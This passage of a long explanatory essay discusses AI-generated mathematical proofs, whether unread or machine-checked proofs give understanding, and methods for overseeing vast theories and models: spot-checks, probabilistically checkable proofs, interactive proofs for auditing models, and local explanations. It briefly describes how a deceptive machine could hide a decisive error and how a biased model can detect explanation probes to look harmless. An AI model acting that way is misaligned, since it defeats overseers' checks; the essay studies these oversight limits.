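Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects that Tao's post merely reports an AI's thoughts. Tao discloses a smaller role for the AI, saying that he discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Weinreich also argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument properly by writing it, so reading and digesting machine-written papers can't replace authorship. This objection is weaker in Tao's case, because he did write an argument and translated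 part of it into the language of his own field.

### Three of OpenAI's proofs in expert hands

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that excludes zeros whose real part is above some fixed number less than 1. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked this proof, but not other recent AI proofs. It was easier for them to understand because it introduces no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relies partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł, who also read it, had pioneered.

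An AI-written proof can be hard to follow even for someone who knows its starting point well. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher describes an OpenAI proof that begins where the researcher's own paper stopped, and expects it to take some time to digest. OpenAI also supplied a document about the model's reasoning, but the researcher found it "interesting but opaque", with an unexplained leap at the decisive step.

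Mathematicians have made the most progress with OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations, and decades of work had reduced the upper bound on ω to about 2.371. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an attempt to extract reusable methods from the October release, notes that the argument takes only 13 pages but doesn't construct an algorithm.

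*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) lists seven other papers that had simplified or extended the proof by 9 November. Its own version gives each polynomial multiplication problem a value, which measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from it. When both polynomials have *a* coefficients, a certain power of this value is at least *a*^(4/3) and at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω). Because both bounds hold for every *a*, 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, and so ω ≤ 9/4.

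Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, isolated the new idea in OpenAI's proof and traced it to an old obstacle. In 1987 Volker Strassen studied a calculation made of two blocks that share some variables. If the blocks could merge into one larger matrix multiplication, the matrix multiplication exponent ω would be below 2.322. But a shared index acts as a row number in one block and a column number in the other, so the blocks don't fit, and researchers spent nearly four decades working around the mismatch. Li found that OpenAI's proof overcomes the mismatch when one takes many copies of the calculation, and named this step the untwisting lemma. Applying the lemma to Strassen's example immediately gives the 2.322 limit, a better bound than any known before OpenAI's work. *What the Machine Invented* identifies essentially the same step as a reusable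 tool.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later supplied the missing algorithm, an explicit method whose exponent can be as close to 9/4 as one likes, though its hidden constants are too large for practical use.

The matrix multiplication and quasi-Riemann results were unusually easy to digest. The matrix proof was short, the quasi-Riemann proof used familiar ideas, and both answered questions that many experts cared about. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis will also interest many experts, but it is thousands of times longer than 13 pages. Most of OpenAI's other results are less famous, so fewer people have a reason to spend weeks studying them.

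### From generation to canonicalisation

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides solving a mathematical problem into five stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it, and writes an exposition that others can follow. Other mathematicians then digest and accept the result, that is, they use it in their own work. In the last stage, canonicalisation, the result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, with the best proof replacing the first.

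AI has sped up the generation and verification of proofs more than their exposition. Tao expects it to get better at exposition too, but thinks proofs can become too polished. Human authors leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. It is hard to learn from a text that makes every step look equally easy, even though it is pleasant to read.

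He expects proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, and well-written papers faster than volunteer referees can assess them. The verification backlog may be the easiest to clear, at least for proofs in Lean. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release and checking them by computer without understanding any of them. But only about 42 percent of the release's main results have Lean versions.

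The later stages depend on the attention of human experts, which Tao calls scarce. AI tools could filter out badly written or poorly checked papers, but he doesn't think they can replace referees, or that authors and their tools alone can bring about acceptance. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting one. He also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result, even one verified by a proof assistant, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet that standard for now.

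Canonicalisation is the slowest stage, and Tao considers it the most valuable and the one AI can speed up least. AI systems also depend on it, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had digested and rewritten over centuries.

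## What is missing when a theory is checked but not understood

Mathematicians can already use the Riemann hypothesis in their work, although nobody can explain why it is true. Decades before AI could produce such a result, philosophers were arguing about whether it would lack anything important. The same question arises for theories of the physical world, where understanding is much harder to do without.

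### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote around 1940 that a mathematical proof must be surveyable. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) explains that he meant people must be able to recognise the proof and reproduce it, though it need not be short or easy. Wittgenstein was thinking of Bertrand Russell's attempt to base arithmetic on logic, in which numbers become something like rows of strokes. Nobody can tell 5,000 strokes from 5,001 by looking. A reader of a long proof in this notation would have to count the strokes and do the sum in ordinary decimals, and the decimal sum, rather than the proof in strokes, would convince them.

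Wittgenstein held that an experiment shows how something came out, while a proof shows that it had to come out that way. By this standard, someone who sees a kernel accept 17.4 million lines has only watched an experiment. *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017) interprets Wittgenstein as setting a condition for calling something a proof, and objects that people don't use the word that way. Mathematicians readily call Alpöge's code a proof, which supports the objection.

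In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem had made mathematics partly empirical. Traditional proofs are convincing, can be written in formal logic, and can be surveyed, meaning that a person can go through them and check them. Even long proofs can be surveyable, and *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021) notes that Tymoczko counted one of 255 pages. But nobody could go through the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko compared their reliance on the computer to an imaginary Mars, where a brilliant mathematician called Simon gives proofs that others can follow, then stops giving them, until "Simon says" counts as a justification. People have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but those reasons come from experience with machines.

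Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability helps people find out whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one, so a computer is just another way to find out. Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori, or knowable by reason alone, however people arrive at them. Even so, he proposed a new category between conjectures and theorems.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer needn't make a person's knowledge empirical. Anyone who works through a long proof relies on memory for the early steps, but that doesn't make the theorem a claim about memory. Burge thought a computer could preserve and pass on reasoning in a similar way, unless there were specific reasons to doubt it. The kernel bugs that AI models found in 2026 are such reasons. Mathematicians responded by running several kernels, and they think the kernels don't share a fault because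 of experience with software. So Teller may be right about what makes Alpöge's code a proof, but Tymoczko's account fits how people came to trust it.

Human checking also depends on experience, since mathematicians accepted Kempe's mistaken proof for eleven years. The more lasting difference is the one O. Bradley Bassler drew in 2006 between local surveyability, where people can go through each step, and global surveyability, where they can see how the whole proof fits together. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians divided the Riemann code among themselves. At a page an hour, each would finish in about nine weeks, and together they would have surveyed every step, but none would know how the proof works. A kernel checks the steps faster and more reliably than they would, but it doesn't show how the steps fit together.

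### What a proof gives people besides a theorem

William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that most of the unease about the four colour theorem came from a desire to understand it rather than from doubts about its truth. In a passage that Avigad (2026) quotes in *Mathematical Understanding*, Thurston measures mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

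In the 1970s he proved a series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than his colleagues could absorb them. Within a few years many had left the subject, partly because they expected him to solve the remaining problems. In his next area he spent more time explaining how he thought, and the area grew. This is his recollection of one field, but OpenAI released hundreds of results across many fields in a day.

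Yehuda Rav made a related argument in 1999 with an imaginary machine called PYTHIAGORA, which instantly says whether any mathematical statement is true. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with such a machine could stop proving things. Rav thought they would then lose most of mathematics, because proofs contain the methods, constructions and connections that people use on other problems. For example, Kempe's proof was wrong, but Heawood used its colour-swapping method to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken built on the same method. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue more generally that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value.

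Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, say that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, say that such a plan shows which parts of the argument are difficult and which are routine, so the reader can judge whether the argument would work elsewhere. The plan also makes mistakes less serious. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear, somebody can probably repair it without abandoning the approach.

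*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) considers what use it is to know that an unreadable proof exists. It points out that a result of the form "if the conjecture is true, then..." remains valid whether or not anyone proves the conjecture. But people often want the part after "then", and a proof establishes it even if nobody can read the proof. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. With a later refinement, a 300-digit number that passes about 950,000 simple checks must be prime. That guarantee depended on an unproved hypothesis until November 2026, and a programmer can now rely on it without understanding any of Alpöge's code.

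*Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes an "accelerationist" view that new concepts, and with them understanding, may emerge once there are enough machine-checked theorems. Supporters of this view note that Newton's calculus came more than a century before anyone justified it rigorously. The comparison is poor because Newton and his successors had a good idea of how calculus worked long before they could prove that it did, whereas Alpöge's proof has been checked but is not understood.

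In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand and that give them insight. They also value proofs because a reader can, in principle, check one without trusting anybody. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a similar worry. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority.

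The point about insight is hard to dispute, but the point about trust is weaker. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the check, and a programmer can first read the proof checker's kernel if it is small. They still have to trust their hardware, but they don't have to take a mathematician's word for anything, whereas someone who cites an ordinary paper from an unfamiliar field usually does.

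### A theorem nobody had read in full

The best reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that long before AI, mathematicians were relying on proofs they hadn't read. The usual example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the ones that can't be broken down into smaller groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

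About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. No one person has read all of it. Even reviewers of single papers admitted in print that they hadn't followed every detail. Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up the overall plan, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. Mathematicians cited the theorem even though one case was still missing, which took another 1,000 pages and wasn't finished until 2004.

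They also knew that the papers contained many mistakes, which they called local errors because they expected they could correct them. Philosophers now call a proof fixable if experts can correct its errors. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, compares fixability with transferability. A proof is transferable if a typical expert could become convinced of the theorem using only the proof and what they already know. The classification is far too long to be transferable to one person.

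*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* argues that a community can have such abilities even if no single member does, much as NASA knew how to build a space shuttle although no single employee did. Each group theorist understood some of the papers, and a few people knew how the papers fitted together. Together they could survey the proof, find the source of an error and correct it.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean for the machine-checked version in 24 days. The agents had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof and many minor mistakes. If Axiom stated the theorem correctly in Lean, group theorists were right to be confident in it. But decades of human reading had not fixed these problems, so a proof-checking kernel is better than a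 community of experts at establishing that a proof is correct.

The example therefore shows that no one person has to understand a whole proof, but it doesn't show that a proof loses nothing if nobody understands its parts. The group theorists feared that outcome. One of them, Stephen Smith, said in 2015 that they were getting old and wanted to write their ideas down before it was too late. When the Riemann proof first appeared, it was already in the state they were trying to prevent, because nobody understood its parts.

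### Opaque models in science

Scientists have relied on calculations they can't follow since they began using computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person couldn't know all those steps, given the kind of mind they have.

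By this definition, every large simulation is opaque, including ones that scientists understand fairly well. Henk de Regt proposed a less demanding test, in which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing the exact calculations. For example, a physicist can see, without tracking individual molecules, that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on the users' skills as well as on the theory, so training can make a theory intelligible to more people.

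The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. A climate model is opaque, but climate scientists know without running it that more carbon dioxide will warm the Earth's surface and cool the stratosphere. By contrast, a person can follow each step of Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, but can't tell whether it will ever stop. De Regt's test is more useful for oversight, because an overseer mainly needs to anticipate what a theory implies.

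Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can gain understanding from a model even if they can't see how it works. She thinks their understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is a neural network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another network was supposed to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces. Knowing how it works would not help much, because nobody has good evidence that faces and orientation are connected in the way its makers suggested.

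The skin cancer case was less secure than it looked. In 2018, researchers who had worked on such a network reported that it had learned to associate rulers with cancer. Doctors often place a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so photographs with rulers more often showed cancer. The evidence linking moles to cancer was as strong as before, but the network was relying partly on the rulers.

Sullivan could reply that this is also link uncertainty, and that researchers can investigate it without understanding the network, for example by adding rulers to pictures of harmless moles. They can do so only after someone has thought to test rulers, though, and a person who knew what the network was responding to wouldn't have to guess.

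### Why a theory of the world has no kernel

A theory of the world is supported only by its record of predictions, so it might fail in a range where it hasn't been tested. A theorem about all complex numbers doesn't carry this risk once a proof assistant's kernel has accepted its proof, because the proof covers every case.

Even in mathematics, a record like that can mislead. The standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number is slightly too high for every large number at which anyone has compared it with the actual count. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. Mathematicians now know that this happens near 1.4 × 10^316, which is far too large for anyone to count the primes below it directly.

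In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed a pattern in the distances of the planets from the Sun. If Earth's distance is 1, the distances are close to 0.4 for Mercury, and then to 0.4 plus 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and so on, doubling each time. Nobody knew why. The pattern, known as Bode's law, began with six planets and a gap:

| Body | Bode's law | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.4 |
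| Venus | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Ceres (found in 1801) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus (found in 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found in 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Bode's law closely predicted the distances of Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres from the Sun before either was discovered, but its prediction for Neptune was off by 29 percent. Nothing in its earlier record showed that this prediction would fail.

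Kepler found his third law from the same planets. The law is T² = a³, where T is the time in years that a planet takes to go round the Sun and a is its average distance from the Sun, in the same units as the table. It gives 165 years for Neptune, and in 2011 Neptune completed its first orbit since its discovery. By then astronomers had a reason to expect this, because Isaac Newton had shown that the law follows from gravity for any body much lighter than the Sun. Before Newton, they could not have told from the data alone that Kepler's law would hold for new planets and that a pattern like Bode's would not.

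Averaging over many theories, as in the Scientist AI design, could have given a warning here, but only if the candidates included patterns that fitted the first eight distances and departed from Bode's law at the ninth. A proof checker's result does not depend on which alternative theories are considered.

### What an overseer gains from understanding

An overseer who understands a theory can notice that it answers the wrong question. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It accurately predicted future medical costs for both Black and white patients. But hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7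 to 46.5 percent. Testing the cost predictions would not have exposed the problem, because finding it required someone to ask why certain patients cost more and see that cost was a poor substitute for need.

Understanding can also show where a theory will fail before anyone has tested it there. Newton's explanation of Kepler's third law gives a more general version:

T² = a³ / (M + m)

Here M and m are the masses of the two bodies, measured in Suns. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the correction is tiny for planets. For two stars of the Sun's mass, M + m is 2, and they circle each other in 29 percent less time than Kepler's formula gives. Anyone who knew Newton's argument could have predicted this error from the planets alone, more than a century before astronomers measured the orbits of double stars.

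When a theory fails, somebody who understands it has a better idea of what to change. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted away from its predicted path. Astronomers knew that each term in the calculation stood for the pull of a particular body, so Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the drift. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place and found Neptune within one degree of it. A machine that simply refitted its theory to the new data might instead have added a few correction terms, which would have matched the observations of Uranus without revealing Neptune.

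Understanding a theory doesn't always reveal its limits, though. Mercury's orbit also turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc per century. Le Verrier, who understood the theory as well as anyone alive, proposed another unseen planet, and astronomers spent decades searching for it, but it didn't exist. This time the law of gravity was wrong, and nobody knew how until Albert Einstein replaced it in 1915.

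## Judging a vast theory from its parts: spot-checks and local explanations

Nobody can read all of a theory with ten million statements, but a person can read a few thousand of them, or the few hundred that lead to one answer. In a spot-check, people read a random sample of the statements to estimate how much of the theory is wrong. A local explanation explains why the theory gives one particular answer.

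### What a random sample can show

Suppose a machine writes a medical theory of 10 million statements, and an expert can check any one of them in a minute. Checking them all would take 83 years of full-time work, while checking 3,000 would take 50 hours.

If experts pick 3,000 statements at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of all the statements are false. If 0.1 percent were false, each pick would have a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, and the chance of 3,000 correct picks in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The size of the theory hardly matters, so the same sample would support the same conclusion about a billion statements.

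But 0.1 percent of 10 million is 10,000 false statements, and a sample of 3,000 will usually miss a smaller number:

| False statements in the theory | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single false statement, the experts would have to check 95 percent of the theory.

Sampling suits errors that are frequent and have independent effects. If doctors look up one statement in the theory at a time, an error rate of 0.1 percent means about one wrong answer in a thousand. But if each answer depends on 700 statements, about half of the answers will depend on at least one false statement. In a proof, one false step can invalidate the conclusion, and a random sample will almost certainly miss it.

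The experts also have to recognise a false statement when they see it on its own. A sentence about "fire" may look correct even though the variable named "fire" tracks hot days. They can improve their chances of catching a serious error by concentrating on statements that many conclusions depend on, but a deceptive machine could put the decisive error in a statement that looks unimportant.

### Proofs that fail in many places

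Sudan (2009) explains in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* that spot-checks work badly on ordinary proofs because a single well-hidden error can be enough to "prove" a false statement. In the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way to rewrite formal proofs so that any attempt to prove a false statement contains errors in many places.

The first step is to turn the proof into a row of bits. A computer can translate the question "Does this theorem have a proof of at most a million symbols?" into a long list of conditions, each involving only three bits. For example, one condition might require that at least one of three things is true: bit 5 is 1, bit 80 is 0, or bit 212 is 1. Anyone who has such a proof can work out a row of bits that meets every condition. If no such proof exists, every row breaks at least one condition. But a row may break only one condition out of n, so checking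 one at random would find the error with probability only 1/n.

The second step is to encode the row so that changing any part of it changes almost all of the encoded text. One way is to use points on a line or curve. To encode the numbers 3 and 5, we can draw the straight line that has height 3 at position 0 and height 5 at position 1, then write down its heights at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13. If the second number were 6, the text would be 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18. Two different lines meet at most once, so these texts differ everywhere except at position 0. Longer messages need polynomial curves, which can meet more often, but still at only a small share of positions if the text is long enough.

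The conditions also become equations between curves. If the row breaks even one condition, the two sides of an equation are different curves, and they disagree almost everywhere. The checker picks a few places at random and tests whether the values there could come from a single curve and whether the equations hold. A false proof either has values that don't fit a curve, which the first test is likely to expose, or uses a curve that breaks a condition, which the second is likely to expose.

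Under the resulting theorem, known as the PCP theorem, a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. In a version by Johan Håstad that Sudan describes, the checker reads three bits and rejects a false claim almost half the time. After twenty independent repetitions, it has read 60 bits, and the chance that it has missed a false claim is only about one in a million. By comparison, someone who reads 20 random steps of an ordinary 10-million-step proof has a two-in-a-million chance of finding a single false step.

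### Why the method needs a formal statement

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) presented an early version of this method in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*. They had in mind proofs too long for one person to check, such as those of the four colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. A computer can turn a theorem into conditions on bits only if the statement includes every definition, axiom and rule of logic that the proof uses. Babai and colleagues expected such statements to be very large and ugly, but manageable for computers.

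The statement also needs an encoding that magnifies small changes. Otherwise, a checker that reads only a few bits could miss a slight change and accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

In this way, a computer could check that "this drug is safe for the liver" follows from the medical theory's statements, but not that those statements are true.

Rewriting a proof also makes it longer. Sudan gives n^1,000,000 as an optimistic estimate for the length of Håstad's version, where n is the length of the original. By that formula, even a two-bit proof would grow to far more bits than there are atoms in the visible universe. Later versions are only slightly longer than the original proof, but the checker has to read more bits than in Håstad's version.

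Lean proofs now have little need for the method, because kernels can check every step of even the longest ones. A reader who teaches the PCP theorem, commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), says that Lean has made the theorem obsolete for checking proofs. The theorem remains relevant to computations that would take too much computing to repeat. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* surveys efforts to make related methods practical for customers who rent computers they can't inspect. Neither a kernel's check nor reading 60 random bits explains why a theorem is true.

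### Checking a learned model with its maker's help

A model fitted to data doesn't come with a theorem, but its maker may be able to supply evidence that others can check with little effort. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) study a verifier with little data and a prover with a lot, who may be dishonest. The prover claims that a model is almost as accurate as the best one in some family of models.

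The verifier can easily estimate the model's error from a random sample. But an error rate of 15 percent could be close to the best possible result or very poor, and finding the best model in the family for comparison might require far more data than the verifier has.

Suppose the model diagnoses a disease whenever a blood-test result is above a certain cutoff. The prover claims that 10 percent of people are ill and have a result below 40, while another 10 percent are healthy and have a result above 40. Any cutoff of 40 or more misses the whole first group, and any cutoff of 40 or less misdiagnoses the whole second group, so every cutoff is wrong for at least 10 percent of people. The verifier can confirm this by estimating only those two percentages, and then knows that the model makes at most one and a half times as many mistakes as the best cutoff.

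For a family of models with many cutoffs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a prover's help reduces the data a verifier needs to roughly the square root of what it would need to estimate the best possible error on its own. Ignoring constants, that could mean 100 samples instead of 10,000. They suggest that scientists could use similar methods to check some studies without repeating them in full. But they construct another family for which verifying a model takes almost as much data as finding one, so a prover's help doesn't always save much data.

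Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, consider functions that depend on only k of their n yes-or-no inputs. The number of random examples the verifier needs grows with 2^k but doesn't depend on n. The verifier therefore needs no more examples to find the best function of five inputs when there are 20,000 to choose from than when there are 20. The proof assumes that every combination of input values is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

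Sometimes people only need to know how well a model behaves on average, not whether a better one exists. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the model's owner can do most of the scoring. Suppose the owner claims that 99 percent of a chatbot's answers are harmless, and an auditor wants to detect an exaggeration of a few percentage points. The auditor collects 10,000 fresh questions and the owner scores all the answers. To raise the average by one percentage point, the owner would have to falsify at least 100 scores. Rescoring 300 answers at random would then give the auditor a 95 percent chance of catching at least one falsified score.

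In general, to detect a gap of size g, the auditor has to score a number of answers proportional to 1/g instead of 1/g². The auditor still needs about 1/g² fresh questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this in most cases if the questions have to come from real use. The two parties also have to score answers nearly the same way. If their scores differ by 2 percentage points on average, the method can't reliably detect a gap of 4 points or less.

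The guarantee covers only an average, so it allows rare but serious failures. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions once in a million conversations would pass the test. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a possible way around part of this problem, in which two competing provers help the verifier decide which of two models is better. Random samples can't distinguish the models until one of the samples happens to be a case where they differ. A prover with an interest in exposing the worse model could point to such a case directly.

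### Testing selected steps of a long proof

People can also choose the parts that matter most instead of sampling at random. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, propose that physicists do this with long machine-written proofs by isolating manageable steps, deriving them again by familiar methods or testing them numerically, and checking that the formal theorem matches the physical claim.

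They tried the approach on a human-written proof. In 2024 Wojciech De Roeck and three colleagues proved that heat doesn't flow normally along certain disordered chains of quantum particles, because rare stretches act as insulators. For the argument to work, these stretches mustn't be too rare, so their probability can fall no faster than exponentially with their length.

The proof constructs an insulating stretch by repeatedly applying a transformation that removes disturbances a few at a time. A step fails if a disturbance is too strong compared with the energy difference it has to overcome. Scardicchio and Sondhi wrote a program, with help from Claude, that applies a similar transformation to random chains of up to 32 particles and records how many chains pass each step.

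They could calculate the first failure rate by hand. It is about 1.5t per particle for a disturbance of strength t. At t = 0.02, roughly 38 percent of 32-particle chains should therefore survive the first step. The simulations agreed closely with the formula. The failure rates fell quickly at later steps, as the argument requires. For the weakest disturbances they tested, chains survived all the steps one million to ten million times more often than the proof guarantees.

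Another test checked whether the effects of each step fade with distance, as the proof implies. They did fade in the simulations, but in one comparison they were about 470 times stronger than the proof's limit. Scardicchio and Sondhi think this is most likely because their steps don't correspond exactly to those in the proof, but they say the reason isn't entirely clear. A person who tests a simplified version of an argument may not be able to tell whether a discrepancy comes from the argument or from the simplification.

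The theorem concerns chains of any length, so simulations of 32 particles can't establish it. A kernel would be much better for that. But the simulations gave the physicists a clearer idea of how the argument works and where it might stop working. Near t = 0.08, the failure rates of the first three steps became about equal, which suggests that insulating stretches may become too rare if the disturbance is stronger.

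They also had help choosing what to test. De Roeck and his co-author François Huveneers had spent much of a week in Oxford explaining their main ideas to a group of physicists. Nobody can yet do the same for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians would first have to find out which of its 819,000 theorems and lemmas are important.

### Explaining one answer with a simpler model

If people only want to know why a model gave a particular answer, they can replace it with a simpler model that gives similar answers in cases like that one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, a popular method of this kind. LIME generates many variations of the case and records the original model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to these predictions, counting the variations closest to the case more heavily. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a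 few features, and its weights are the explanation.

Suppose a model predicts that a car's braking distance in metres is its speed in kilometres per hour, squared and divided by 200. At 100 km/h, the distance is 50 metres. A straight line fitted close to that speed is approximately

distance = 50 + 1 × (speed − 100)

According to the explanation, each extra kilometre per hour adds about a metre to the stopping distance. At 105 km/h the line gives 55 metres and the model gives 55.1. At 50 km/h the line gives 0 metres, as if the car could stop instantly, while the model gives 12.5. The line approximates the model well near 100 km/h, but relying on it at other speeds would be dangerous.

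When a model has one feature, the user can draw the curve and see how far an explanation applies, but this is hard to know when there are hundreds. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's explanations also differ between runs because the method varies the input at random.

SHAP, another widely used method, divides the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the features. To estimate a feature's contribution, it compares predictions made with the feature's actual value to predictions made with values from other cases. Both LIME and SHAP can therefore test a model on combinations that never occur in reality, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that an adversary can exploit this to make the explanations of a biased model look harmless. The model only has to detect the artificial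 cases and give unbiased predictions for them.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The methods' rankings of the features had median correlations below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

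Some of this apparent disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. In the braking example, a method that measures slopes gives one metre for each km/h. A method that compares the car with a stationary one attributes all 50 metres to speed. Both results are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods measure the same quantity before concluding that either is unreliable.

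An explanation method may measure exactly what it is defined to measure and still not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two common methods, have both properties.

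An example with a single feature shows the problem. Let x be the dose of a drug as a multiple of a patient's current dose, and suppose two models predict the benefit:

first model: benefit = x

second model: benefit = 3x − 2x²

Both models predict no benefit without the drug and a benefit of 1 at the current dose. If the comparison case is a patient who takes none, completeness requires both explanations to give the dose a contribution of 1. But a higher dose would increase the benefit in the first model and reduce it in the second, where it has already peaked. A doctor therefore can't tell from the explanation whether to raise or lower the dose.

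Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model families as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who relies only on such an explanation can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at questions of this kind. The theorem doesn't apply to purely linear models, on which these methods work well. They recommend running the model itself on many nearby cases. In the example, the second model predicts a benefit of 1.08 at nine-tenths of the current dose and 0.88 at eleven-tenths, which answers the doctor's question about the model.

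Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found with SHAP. If people's height and arm span are almost perfectly correlated, one model may rely on height and an equally accurate one on arm span. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can simultaneously reflect what each model uses, stay the same across equally good models, and always place one feature above the other. The core of the proof is four lines long and has been checked in Lean. One solution is to report a tie between height and arm span, which is less informative but doesn't mislead anyone about the world.

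### Cutting out the part behind an answer

An explicit theory allows a more exact kind of local explanation, because people can follow its statements directly. Programmers have used a technique called slicing since around 1980. They start from one result and work backwards, keeping every line that could have affected it, then every line that could have affected those lines, and so on. Running only this slice gives the same result as running the whole program.

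The same procedure works for a causal graph. To explain why an alarm went off, a reader keeps only the alarm's causes, the causes of those causes and the rules that connect them. A medical theory may contain thousands of other mechanisms, but the reader can ignore any that can't affect the alarm. In a formal proof, the reader can similarly keep only the lemmas on which a particular conclusion depends.

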